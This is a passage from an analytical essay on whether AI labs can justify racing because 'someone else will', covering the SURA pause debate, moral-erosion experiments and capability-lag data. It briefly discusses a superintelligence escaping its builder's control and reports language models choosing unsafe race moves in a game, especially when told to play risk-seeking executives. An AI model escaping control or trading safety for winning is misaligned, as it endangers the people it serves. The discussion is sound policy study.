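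The lesser-evil defence is also harder to establish, because a lesser evil is justified only if no better option is available. If every lab could pause together without unacceptable losses, building carefully would not be the least harmful choice. So anyone who uses this defence should have tried seriously to bring about a joint pause. The defence also covers only what is needed to prevent the greater harm. It might cover training a model, but it wouldn't cover lobbying against audits that would also restrain careless rivals.

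Jim can also see the captives and the guns, whereas a developer has only her own estimate of how dangerous her rivals are. She should want someone with no stake in the answer to check that estimate.

### The dispute over stopping alone

In autumn 2026, several writers who all consider AI extremely dangerous disagreed about what this means for the labs. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, began the dispute with a post called *Against SURA*. SURA is his abbreviation for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". In a passage quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, Alexander says its supporters believe that companies that take the danger seriously must stop even if they expect the race to continue without them. He says they also think these companies' employees should quit, including those who work on safety and those who think their company is better than its competitors,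 and that countries should unilaterally ban or heavily restrict AI progress. Alexander objects that there is "no plan for what happens if race dynamics continue anyway".

Alexander supports a negotiated pause. Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI* is a dialogue in which one speaker keeps proposing an enforceable agreement with China, and the other keeps replying that America can't pause alone. Alexander disagrees with SURA about what happens if no agreement comes. His Plan A is to work for a global pause. His fallback, Plan C, is for careful companies to get as far ahead as they can, stop when their AI is about to become dangerous, and use the lead to make it safe. They then release it just before less careful companies catch up.

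According to Mowshowitz, Alexander thinks many actions that help one plan hurt the other. Plan A needs public awareness, educated politicians and ways to verify an agreement, while Plan C needs AI companies that take alignment seriously. If every worried employee left, they might alert the public, but only unworried people would remain at the labs. Alexander thinks Plan A is better but will probably fail, so he sees much of humanity's hope in Plan C. This is a version of the strong form of the argument, since he believes careful people would make things worse by leaving.

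Mowshowitz agrees that Plan A may well fail and considers this Alexander's strongest point. But he expects a reasonable number of public resignations would help both plans, even if everyone leaving would damage Plan C. He also thinks the world as a whole should prepare for both, but an individual or group need not.

Mowshowitz is harsher about Alexander's comparison between building frontier AI and using it. He sees it as just the argument that doing an evil thing is fine because someone else will do it, and he writes, "I fully reject it". Glover's principle helps explain why the comparison is weak. A subscriber might contribute one part in many millions of a company's revenue, while an engineer might contribute one part in a few thousand of its research. Parfit's principle could still put both in the group that causes the harm, so the difference is one of degree.

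Mowshowitz says he is not a deontologist (someone who thinks certain acts are wrong whatever their results), but he thinks racing to superintelligence looks "rather deontologically evil". He allows that a person might still have to do it as a lesser evil after weighing the harms and benefits, as long as she doesn't pretend it is anything else.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects to Plan C on different grounds. *Contra Scott on SURA* (Vitalik, 2026) applies a standard from Alexander's earlier writing, which recommends methods that work better for people who are in the right. Logical debate meets this standard because good people should be able to bring better evidence, but violence doesn't, because a bad person can hit just as hard. Buterin argues that racing fails the standard as violence does. Any company that thinks it is the good one can follow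 Plan C, so he thinks the plan amounts to the same thing as the openly nationalistic plan of racing to dominate.

The objection is strong because a careless lab that believes itself careful would follow the same advice. But it doesn't show that every lab is equally careless, and one of them may really be the safest. In a reply to Buterin, Alexander said his first choice was a pause that included governments and his second a pause among the most careful companies. If the bargaining failed, he saw no reason to press the better side to surrender. He compared refusing to surrender with voting for the less bad of two parties, supplying arms to Ukraine, keeping nuclear weapons while one's enemies have them, and staying on Twitter so that bad people don't dominate it.

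Pace (2026) quotes this reply in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* and offers other comparisons. In one, a Mexican drug cartel is preparing to overthrow the government, so a second militia prepares to do so first, promising to arrest the cartel and restore democracy afterwards. Pace asks whether the government should reward the second militia or arrest it too. In another, people fight a lethally addictive social network by building an equally lethal one, which they plan to fix after everyone has joined.

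Alexander's nuclear comparison misses an important difference: a government can keep its bombs in their silos, where they deter an attack without harming anyone, but a superintelligence might escape control as soon as someone builds it, even if the builder meant well. Pace's example accounts for this risk but assumes a government that can arrest both militias. The United States could restrain all its own labs, but nobody can restrain both the United States and China. The analogies on both sides mostly restate the disagreement about whether careful building is dangerous in itself and whether anyone can stop careless builders.

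### How much depends on alignment

The disagreement also depends on how likely a careful lab is to solve alignment during a race. Alexander puts the overall chance of doom at 25 percent and thinks a really good version of Plan C would work more than 90 percent of the time. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where much of the dispute took place, told him it was "extremely wild" to expect one side to solve alignment with a lead of six to twelve months. Mowshowitz is unsure but thinks a risk above 90 percent is easy to imagine. The approach might not work, the labs might carry it out badly, or people might solve alignment and then do something disastrous with the AIs.

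Suppose that humanity would have a 95 percent chance of surviving with a global pause and a 75 percent chance with a race. If a company raises the chance of a pause from 10 to 15 percent by stopping for good, it raises humanity's overall chance of survival by one percentage point (5 percent of the 20-point difference). That benefit disappears if the company's absence lowers the chance of surviving a race by more than about 1.2 points.

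If the chance of surviving a race is only 10 percent, the same action is worth 4.25 points, and the company should stop unless stopping would lower that 10 percent by more than 5 points. It should therefore be willing to give up as much as half of humanity's chance of surviving a race for a slightly better chance of avoiding one. Two people can agree about how much influence a company has and still give it opposite advice, because they disagree about the chance of surviving a race.

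If public resignations also make a race safer, as Mowshowitz expects of reasonable ones, they help regardless of the chance of solving alignment, as long as a pause is safer than a race. Alexander's case against them works only if the departures make the labs more dangerous.

Other arguments in the dispute don't depend on these probabilities. Buterin's objection would apply even if alignment were fairly easy, because careless labs could still mistake themselves for careful ones. A lab would also share responsibility for a catastrophe regardless of how likely it had been. Mowshowitz's claim that racing is evil in itself requires only a serious risk, and Alexander's own figure of 25 percent is high enough. The lesser-evil defence does depend on the chance of solving alignment, because it fails if a careful lab's system would be as deadly as its rival's.

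### A pause that can end

Alexander's strongest complaint against SURA is that it has no plan for failure. Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, replied on 3 November in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026) that a pause can include one. He accuses Alexander of attacking a weak version of the idea and admitting it deep in his own post.

In Irving's version, a frontier lab announces that it has stopped its frontier training runs, and perhaps its smaller capabilities experiments too. It moves the staff who did this work to alignment and products instead of firing them. If other labs don't pause in response, it resumes training. The lab defines the pause in terms of its own teams and projects, which is much easier than agreeing on a definition with everyone else. It also offers to work with other companies and countries on a stronger pause.

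This addresses much of the worry about Plan C, since the careful staff stay at the company and it can still sell its existing models, but the company loses some of its lead. Suppose it pauses for three months and each month of lead adds one percentage point to the chance of survival. Using the earlier figures, someone who thinks a race is 75 percent survivable should support the pause only if it raises the chance of a global pause by at least 15 points. For someone who thinks a race is 10 percent survivable, about 3.5 points would be enough. Both thresholds fall if the reassigned staff make useful progress on alignment during those months.

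A lab could instead promise to pause only if its rivals do, and Alexander's side might expect companies to accept this more readily. Irving disagrees, because the company would have to promise to act on ambiguous evidence about what its competitors were doing and why, and companies tend not to act on such evidence. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a hostile Tech Trenches blog post about Anthropic, calls a pledge that applies only if every rival joins "a pledge that never has to be kept", because one rival never will.

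Ambiguous evidence is a problem again when Irving's pause is due to end. If a rival cancels its largest training run but continues its smaller experiments, a company that is eager to resume could say that nobody followed. That would be harder if it had announced beforehand how long it would wait, which rivals counted and what they had to do. Outsiders also need to know what the company was planning before it paused. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date for the training run it delayed, so outsiders can't confirm the delay.

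In Astral Codex Ten's dialogue, the supporter of a pause suggests something similar for governments. The United States and China would build the means to monitor each other's data centres and agree in advance on a red line that would start a pause and on the conditions for ending it. People could keep using existing models throughout. That way, the two governments would not have to start negotiating during an emergency.

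A lab could also learn something about its rivals by announcing a pause with a fixed end date. A rival that wants to win at any cost can keep working and gain three months. A rival that would prefer joint restraint, as in a stag hunt, has a reason to join before the pause ends. If nobody joins, the lab has some evidence that the others would carry on. The evidence is limited, because a rival that refuses at first may agree later, after an accident, but a lab relying on the lesser-evil defence ought to want it.

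### Spending a lead

Plan C builds on an older idea, that a careful lab in the lead can pause without falling behind. The lab keeps working until its AI is close to being dangerous, then pauses for slightly less time than its rival needs to catch up.

The lab stops late because alignment researchers can learn more from stronger models. *AI pause will likely backfire* argues that alignment research may not flourish while capabilities research is on hold. It points out that before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, alignment researchers had no general AI system to study, so they did theory, philosophy and occasional small experiments. This is a reason not to stop early, but it is a much weaker reason for a lab to continue once it has a very capable model to study.

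To choose when to pause, the lab has to know how close its systems are to becoming dangerous. If it pauses too soon, it uses up its lead studying models that teach it little, and if it pauses too late, the pause is useless. Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, doubts that labs would notice in time. In the interview discussed in Zvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, he says methods of assessing risk are probably not mature enough to show when things are starting to go wrong.

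The lab also has to know how far ahead it is of each competitor. If an equally careful company is three weeks behind, the lab may be able to pause for longer than three weeks if the two can agree to stop together. The length of the pause then depends on their lead over the nearest company that would carry on carelessly. But the careful companies have to agree on which company that is, and each would have to trust the others not to restart first.

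Even a correct estimate of the lead may become outdated. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese labs six to seven months behind American ones, and 13 to 14 if they couldn't follow closely. A leader that stops releasing models may therefore be able to pause for longer than today's gap suggests, because its rivals would have less to learn from. But the pause could also be shorter if AI speeds up AI research. If a rival is six months behind at today's pace and its own AI systems then make its researchers three times as fast, it would catch up with the paused leader in two months.

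A careful lab could lose its lead at once if its system were stolen. In the same interview, Christiano says that if a lab built a very powerful AI and delayed its release for safety reasons, there is a good chance that the system, or the techniques for building it, would leak or be stolen. This is a serious problem for Plan C, in which careful companies create a dangerous system and hold it back while they make it safe, because the careless rival might get the system before the safety work was finished. A lab should therefore secure its models before it builds the dangerous one, and if it can't, it should stop earlier. Christiano wants frontier labs to pause progress on algorithms until their security and alignment work are ready.

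Finally, the lab needs a realistic idea of how much safety work it can do in the time available. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, expects that AIs may do most of the alignment research, but says the amount of time they have will still matter. Writing for himself and not for Anthropic, he worries that restraint could backfire by giving ground to authoritarian governments. Even so, he argues strongly for being able to stop. If humanity can survive only by significantly restraining AI development, he says, people who refuse to consider restraint are in effect planning to die.

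A leader would also have to keep its promise to stop, at a time when its newest model was worth the most money and the evidence of danger was probably still in dispute. It would be more likely to do so if it had written down the conditions for stopping beforehand and given outside evaluators the authority to decide when its models had met them.

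## Experiments on the "someone else will" excuse

People may behave worse when they have this excuse, whether or not it is a good one. Economists have tested this by offering participants money to harm a third party, then comparing people who decide alone with people who know that somebody else may do the harm if they refuse.

### Mice and markets

In *Morals and Markets*, Falk and Szech (2013) let participants choose between saving a mouse's life and receiving money. BioEdge reports that several hundred people took part and that the mice were "surplus" animals that laboratories no longer needed. The laboratories would otherwise have killed them, so anyone who turned down the money saved a mouse.

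In an experiment by Falk and Szech, some participants decided alone whether to let a mouse die for money. Others took part in a market, where either one buyer and one seller or several of each bargained over money they could share only if a mouse died. Of those who decided alone, 45.9 percent let a mouse die for €10, compared with 75.9 percent in the market. The price of a mouse's life also fell sharply when more traders took part. Falk and Szech concluded that markets erode moral values.

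This comparison mixes several influences. According to Boing Boing's *How markets allow people to violate their moral codes* (2013), Szech suggested that traders focus on profit, share the guilt with other traders and see others breaking the same moral rules. They may also think, "If I don't buy or sell, someone else will."

Other economists have since found simpler explanations for both results. Matthias Sutter and colleagues (2020) showed that prices in such markets can fall even if sellers care no less about the mice, because competing sellers undercut one another whatever they are selling. Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Yagiz Özdemir (2023) pointed out that Falk and Szech's participants decided once when alone but repeatedly in the market. When people in both settings decided repeatedly, the difference disappeared.

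If that is right, repetition made people more willing to kill, and the mouse market is weak evidence about the replacement excuse. The result is still worrying for AI labs, which decide again with each new model whether to go ahead.

### One of eight

In *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, Falk, Neuber and Szech (2020) later removed the market and varied how much each person's decision mattered. Some participants decided alone whether to take money in exchange for the death of one mouse. Others decided simultaneously in groups of eight, with eight mice at stake, and all eight mice died if even one member took the money. Significantly more people agreed to the killing in groups than alone.

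If each of the other seven members has a 45.9 percent chance of taking the money, as in the first experiment, all seven refuse only 1.4 percent of the time. A member who refuses therefore saves about a tenth of a mouse on average, compared with a whole mouse if she were deciding alone.

But her influence depends on what she believes about the others. If she thinks each of them has a 10 percent chance of taking the money, there is a 48 percent chance that all seven refuse, and her refusal saves nearly four mice on average. That gives her more reason to refuse than if she were alone. At about 26 percent, she has as much reason as she would alone, and if she thinks most of them will take the money, she has almost none.

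*Organizations, Diffused Pivotality and Immoral Outcomes*, an early version of the study by Falk and Szech, found that people were more likely to kill mice the less they thought their own decision mattered. Some of them may have wanted the money first and then persuaded themselves that others would take it. Falk and Szech also asked uninvolved observers for their beliefs, and concluded that beliefs about being pivotal were a main driver of the results. Falk and colleagues found the same pattern in a second experiment with a charity instead of mice, and the effect grew when people repeated the task.

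These participants may not have been making excuses, since someone who cares about mice can reasonably take the €10 if they correctly believe that refusing would save a tenth of a mouse on average. The experiment shows that people respond to being replaceable, but it doesn't show whether they are calculating the consequences or looking for an excuse.

### Whether a norm blocks the excuse

A person who cares only about results should respond to being replaceable whether or not others condemn the act. If condemnation changes that response, the excuse must work at least partly as a justification.

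Bartling and Özdemir tested this excuse by offering participants a selfish action that another person could take if they declined. In the working paper *The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets* (2017), they reported that people were more inclined to act selfishly if somebody else could do so in their place when no social norm existed, but did not use this excuse when a norm classed the action as immoral. In the published version (2023), they more cautiously describe the data as "consistent with the possibility" that a clear norm limits the effect of the excuse.

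Andreas Ziegler, Giorgia Romagnoli and Theo Offerman got a less encouraging result in a market. In most earlier experiments, each participant could trade at most one unit, so people who had already traded couldn't replace someone who refused, and a refusal often prevented some harm. Ziegler and his co-authors compared this with markets where each person could trade several units. In those markets, others can easily replace anyone who refuses, and the least scrupulous trader largely determines how much harm happens.

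The abstract for a University of Bologna seminar on their work reports "full erosion of morals" in multi-unit markets but not in single-unit ones. They attribute the difference mainly to the replacement excuse. Changes in social norms did not explain it, so people apparently still thought the trades were wrong but made them anyway. *If I don't buy it, someone else will*, a 2024 conference abstract, likewise describes the result as an erosion of "norm compliance".

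The two findings may be compatible. A norm might hold when one other person could step in, and fail when people repeatedly see others break it in trades. If so, condemning the building of dangerous AI would do more good while few companies were building it than after a large market had formed.

The effect on behaviour in Ziegler's experiment partly persisted after the markets closed. Traders also came to believe that other people were less moral than they really were, probably because the least scrupulous people do most of the trading in a market like this and those who hold back are easy to overlook. The same could happen in AI, where the companies that race are easy to see and few people notice the researchers who declined to join them.

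### How far to trust one experiment

Results like these can depend on how the experiment is designed. For *Competition and moral behavior* (2023), Huber, Dreber and colleagues asked many research teams to design their own tests of whether competition makes people behave less morally, then ran 45 of the designs with more than 18,000 participants.

Competition made behaviour slightly worse on average, but the effects differed between designs by much more than chance would explain, and Huber and colleagues warn against generalising from any single design. They studied competition in general, so their small average does not measure the strength of the replacement excuse. Still, the jump from 45.9 to 75.9 percent in the mouse market looks unusual beside it. The finding about pivotality is better supported because it held with both mice and a charity, though the same research group ran both experiments.

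### When competition leaves ethics alone

Even a trader who thinks "someone else will" may have no reason to lower her standards. In *The Morality of Markets*, Dewatripont and Tirole (2024) argue that competition doesn't change the ethical behaviour of profitable firms. In their model, a firm chooses a price and how much to spend on a moral action that some customers will pay extra for.

Suppose a precaution costs a firm €3 per customer. Customers would pay €1 more for it, and the owner would give up as much as €2.50 of profit per customer to have a clear conscience. If the firm takes the precaution and raises its price by €1, it keeps its customers and earns €2 less on each. That is less than €2.50, so the owner takes the precaution.

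The number of rivals does not affect this decision. If a new competitor appears, the firm has to offer its customers a better deal. But the precaution still costs €2 per customer, and cutting the price is a better way to compete than dropping the precaution.

The argument fails if the firm can't adjust its price. In an earlier paper, Dewatripont and Tirole found that where suppliers can't freely set their fees, as in much of medicine, more competition makes unethical behaviour more likely. A doctor who can't charge less might attract patients by prescribing antibiotics they don't need. Competition can also reduce a firm's profit until it can't cover the cost of acting ethically. If the firm in the example earned only €1 per customer before taking the precaution, the precaution would make it lose money. Dewatripont and Tirole therefore expect that intense competition may lower the standards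 of nonprofits and highly ethical suppliers, who spend the most on maintaining their standards.

In a comment on the paper, Baland (2026) points out that customers in the model observe the moral action perfectly. If they couldn't see the precaution, they would pay nothing extra for it. It would then cost the owner the full €3, and she would drop it however few rivals she had.

AI labs resemble the exceptions more than the rule. Customers can't see most of what a lab does to make a model safe. A lab that relies on investors to cover its losses can spend money on its principles only if they agree. OpenAI began as a nonprofit and Anthropic presents itself as unusually careful, so both are the kind of firm whose standards competition may lower. A lab can make up for a weaker chatbot by charging less, but a lower price would not help it if a rival reached superintelligence first.

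### People and language models in an AI race

None of these experiments was about AI, but Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) simulated an AI race in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. Each participant played a company racing against one other participant. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and had a higher immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last.

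The player who got furthest won 100 points, worth £2, or the two split the prize if they tied. But a winner risked a "setback" that wiped out everything they had earned. The risk was proportional to how often they had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group. The rules make it possible to calculate what two players would earn on average if they always made the same choice:

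| Maximum risk | Each earns if both always choose Safe | Each earns if both always choose Unsafe | Unsafe choices people made |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 points | 61 points | 64% |
| 60% | 59 points | 27 points | 56% |
| 90% | 59 points | 7 points | 56% |

When the maximum risk was 90 percent, people still chose Unsafe more than half the time, even though two players who always did so would lose nearly everything. Players are tempted to choose Unsafe occasionally. In a nine-round race against someone who always chooses Safe, a player who chooses Unsafe once wins the whole prize with only a 10 percent chance of a setback, and earns about 99 points on average.

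Fernández Domingos and Han expected people to choose Safe more often at 90 percent than at 60, and expected participants' attitudes to risk to predict their choices. Neither prediction held. The study's main findings come from looking for patterns in the data afterwards, so they are less certain. The clearest is that a player's odds of choosing Unsafe more than doubled if the rival had chosen it in the previous round.

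The evidence for the title's claim, that falling behind drives unsafe choices, is weaker. In the fullest statistical model, players who were behind were significantly more likely to choose Unsafe only when both sides had just chosen Safe, and that result was barely significant. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those who were ahead had a higher estimated chance of choosing it again than those who were behind. Every player had a rival, so the experiment can't show how people would have behaved without one.

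*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2026) had seven language models play the same game. Over the first five rounds, the models' rate of choosing Unsafe ranged from 17 percent (GPT-5-nano) to 83 percent (Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite), compared with 56 percent for people. Claude Opus 5 almost always chose Unsafe when the risk was low and almost never when it was high, following the incentives in the table much more closely than the human players did.

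These results are poor evidence about how AI systems would behave in a real race. When Pham and colleagues tested a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on the game, it recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22 percent of the time. It wasn't one of the seven models in the comparison, which may have kept track better. Choices also depended heavily on instructions. Telling models to play as a risk-seeking executive instead of a cautious one raised Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. Pham and colleagues call their findings exploratory.

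### From participants to AI developers

The evidence that people do more harm when they think they are not pivotal is good enough to expect the same of engineers and executives. An engineer in a field of 10,000 has even more reason to feel replaceable than a member of a group of eight. Norms may matter as well, since Bartling and Özdemir's participants used the excuse when no clear norm condemned what they were doing. No clear norm condemns building frontier AI, which is well paid and widely admired. *Pacing the Frontier* may shift opinion, but it doesn't call the work wrong.

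In the group of eight, the rules made replacement certain, because if one person took the money, all the mice were killed at once. Unlike the participants, an AI developer has to estimate how soon others would act and how much of the harm they would do, and she probably has a stake in the answer. The excuse might therefore affect developers more than participants, since an uncertain estimate leaves more room for wishful thinking.

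The participants also faced no harm themselves, whatever happened to the mice, whereas a developer who fears extinction expects to die too. The race game comes a little closer, since players risked their own earnings and still often chose Unsafe, but they could lose only a few pounds. Larger personal risks might make people more careful, though a frontier lab also pays far more than €10. No experiment can ethically offer people a fortune to risk killing everyone.

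Finally, the people in the race game were anonymous strangers who couldn't talk to one another. Researchers at competing labs often know each other, change employers and sign joint statements, so they can find out what their rivals would do. They could start with an anonymous survey asking lab staff whether they would support stopping if other labs stopped too, and what share of their colleagues they expected to say yes. If staff greatly underestimated their colleagues' support, they would be making the same mistake as Ziegler's traders.

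## How quickly rivals match a leading model

A rival may want to take an absent lab's place but be unable to. Premise 2 is that others would build the system almost as soon, and the dates on which companies have matched one another's models are the most direct evidence about it. Those dates are also relevant to premise 1, because a company that catches up by copying might not have got there alone, and to premise 4, because companies sometimes hurry when a competitor does well.

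### How long a leader stays ahead

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines the results of more than 50 tests into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 had the highest score for 352 days, from March 2023 until Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus. Between then and June 2026, 17 models led, none for as long as 100 days. The median lead lasted about seven weeks.

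The seven-week median understates how long companies stay ahead, because a company's new model often overtakes its own previous one. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days from September 2024, until OpenAI's o1 passed it and led for another 98. No rival beat OpenAI for 194 days, but that period enters the median as two shorter leads. In 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 overtook its o3-pro, and GPT-5 Pro then overtook GPT-5. A lab that stopped would not build its next model either, so how long a company leads matters more for premise 2 than how long one model does.

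Other changes at the top are too small to mean much, because Epoch AI counts any increase in the score. ProPakistani, a news site, reported that Claude Fable 5 had put Anthropic ahead for the first time since 2024, by 161 points to 160 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro. But Epoch AI recalculates old scores as it adds tests, and another edition of the index has GPT-5.5 Pro ahead, 161.3 to 161.0, so the two companies were practically level. According to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, Amodei called Anthropic's six-week training delay "very substantial" because American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart".

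### How far behind the open models are

Most published figures on how quickly rivals catch up compare closed models, which only their developers can run, with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Chinese companies make many of the best open-weight models, so people also use these figures to estimate how far behind China is.

Researchers usually measure the gap by taking a strong open-weight model and finding how long ago a closed one first did as well. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists several such results. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has made the comparison for individual Chinese models, and Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) has the newest figures. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* and the UK government's AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open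 Weight Models on Cyber?* estimate the gap for hacking alone.

| Source | Date | What they compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months |
| CAISI | April 2026 | General ability, DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General ability, average since January | 4 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | General ability, GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
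| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General ability, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |

Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of model. Epoch AI scores DeepSeek V4 Pro just below GPT-5, which was eight and a half months older, so it agrees with CAISI on that model. But Kimi K2.6, which another Chinese company, Moonshot, released the same week, scored higher. Raschka likewise found that Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind, while Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 93. The four-month average may still be somewhat low, because Epoch AI puts the average gap at 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

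Developers can also tune a model to well-known public tests. According to the LessWrong post *How far behind are open models?*, the gap is almost twice as large on private tests as on public ones. On that basis, Raschka's three months would be nearer six. Private tests may overstate the gap, though, because testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, which may run them less well than their developers would.

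AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short hacking tasks. It also had models attempt a 32-step attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, on a simulated company network called The Last Ones. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as a closed model released four months earlier. In the long attack, it got only as far as a model nearly seven months older. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for most of 2025, so the gap had narrowed. But AISI warned that the narrower gap did not predict how soon open models would match the much larger jumps two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

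Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, caught up with leading American models on some tasks but not others. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that it beat Claude Fable 5, then five weeks old, in tests of building websites and other things users see. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it did worse at hacking. It completed a test called The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable American models completed it in six and seven. On a benchmark of 41 weaknesses in the software behind the Chrome browser, the best American models took full control of the target 20 times on average, and Kimi K3 never did.

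In May, Amodei estimated that China was six to twelve months behind on the most dangerous hacking abilities. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) contrasts that estimate with Kimi K3's arrival ten weeks later as a sign of how quickly a lead can shrink. The hacking results suggest that Amodei's estimate was still reasonable. The argument for racing is about dangerous capabilities, so a five-week lag in building websites is weak support for premise 2.

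Matching a rival's test scores is also easier than replacing its model in paid work. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues claim in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that nobody used DeepSeek's celebrated R1 model of January 2025 for anything of economic value, but that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding jobs that made Anthropic rich.

### Following and inventing

Followers learn from leaders, so a lag of six months does not mean that a rival would have built the system six months later if the leader had never existed. Anson Ho describes how this learning happens in Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Researchers gossip and change jobs, and rivals reconstruct methods from public information. Once one lab has made a breakthrough, others know it is possible and put more effort into it. They can also train on the leader's outputs, which Ho thinks may cut the computing power a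 follower needs several-fold.

So the delay that a leader could cause by stopping has two parts:

delay = observed lag + time the follower saves by following

By the ChinaTalk estimate mentioned earlier, following closely saves Chinese labs about seven months, roughly as long as they are behind now. On these figures, they would be about twice as far behind without a leader to follow as people usually say they are. The observed lag may also be too short, because it is measured between release dates, and Ho thinks OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it.

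Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's answers. Ho estimates that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens (fragments of words) this way, and that about 4 billion are enough to pass on much of a reasoning model's skill. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports a similar accusation against Moonshot by Michael Kratsios, the US government's science adviser, and suggests that Kimi K3's weakness at hacking supports it. The weakness would be consistent with copying if safeguards stopped Claude from demonstrating attacks, leaving Moonshot little to copy. But a company that had put its own effort into coding might show the same pattern, and an accusation from a competitor or its government is not proof.

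A company that developed the leader's method independently should have dated work on it from before the leader's release, and should have needed little that only the leader could have taught it. Independent rivals' results should also be spread out in time, because separate inventors have no reason to finish at the same time.

Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer, are a good test case. OpenAI released the first, o1-preview, in September 2024, and DeepSeek released R1 four months later. DeepSeek had already published GRPO, the training method it used for R1, in February 2024. GRPO rewards a model for answering better than its other attempts at the same problem. OpenAI kept its own training method secret and hid o1's raw working from users, so DeepSeek couldn't simply copy them.

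But OpenAI had announced the most useful fact, that a model kept improving as it did more of this training and as it spent longer on each question. A lab that knows this can safely spend large sums on the method. The timing also suggests that other labs were following OpenAI, since several produced reasoning models within months of o1. But those models may have appeared close together because models strong enough to learn reasoning became available to every lab at about the same time. Ho also reports a rumour that Anthropic reproduced the technique about two weeks after OpenAI announced it. If the rumour is true, Anthropic had either nearly developed the technique already or needed only to learn that it worked.

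DeepSeek would probably have built a reasoning model eventually. Whether it would have done so by January 2025 is much more doubtful, and the available evidence doesn't settle it. R1 was also not quite a replacement for o1-preview. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* compared models on unusual machine-learning problems and found that R1 had not fully caught up. Open models had taken more than a year to match GPT-4 on the same test.

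Biology provides a clearer case of a rival following a leader. After Google DeepMind showed that its AlphaFold 2 system could predict the shapes of proteins, a small academic team built a rival, RoseTTAFold, within seven months. DeepMind did not publish the details of its design until the day the team's own paper came out. Knowing that the task was possible, and the outline of DeepMind's design, was enough for the team to reach about 80 percent on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with about 90 for AlphaFold 2.

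Z.ai's history is better evidence for premise 1. According to Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai released the first model in its GLM series in March 2021 and a much larger one in August 2022, both before ChatGPT. Its first chat model followed in March 2023, 15 weeks after ChatGPT. Z.ai's researchers were building language models regardless of OpenAI, although the chat model looks like a response to ChatGPT.

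### Whether a new competitor hurries the others

Google is the clearest example of a company that moved faster because of a new competitor. It announced a conversational model, LaMDA, in 2021 but did not let the public use it freely. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Within weeks the *New York Times* reported that Google's managers had declared a "code red", and in January 2023 it reported that the company planned to "recalibrate" how much risk it would accept when releasing AI. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February. Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, said of Google in an interview with The Verge that he wanted people to know "we made them dance". Google merged its two main AI laboratories in April.

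ChatGPT led Google to release a chatbot sooner and with less caution, although Altman and Musk had founded OpenAI to keep Google from building advanced AI first. It is less clear how much ChatGPT sped up the development of more capable models at Google. Google was already training very large models in 2022, though merging its laboratories suggests that it meant to speed up research as well.

The same caution applies to later responses. When R1 appeared in January 2025, Altman wrote that it was "invigorating" to have a new competitor and that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". OpenAI released o3-mini 11 days after R1, but it had already announced the approximate date in December. DeepSeek had a clearer effect in China, where Baidu cited it as a reason for dropping its commitment to closed models. The shift toward open models made it easier for other developers to catch up.

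The roles reversed in November 2025, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.4 on Epoch AI's index, above every earlier model. Altman then declared a "code red" of his own and told staff to put other projects aside and improve ChatGPT, according to the *Wall Street Journal*. OpenAI released GPT-5.2, which scored 153.8, on 11 December, 23 days after Gemini 3 Pro. That is too little time to develop a model. Ho's example of a training run takes three months, and OpenAI said it had been working on GPT-5.2 for much longer than the code red lasted. In the short run, then, competition mostly makes companies release existing models earlier, which can leave less time for testing. Over several years, companies can also respond with more money, staff and chips, which speed up development itself.

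A defender could reply that if OpenAI had not startled Google, some other company would have done so later. That is plausible, and it makes the harm a lab does by hurrying its rivals partly replaceable too. But a later shock would still have delayed the race, just as leaving a model to a slower rival delays the model.

### How many companies could step in

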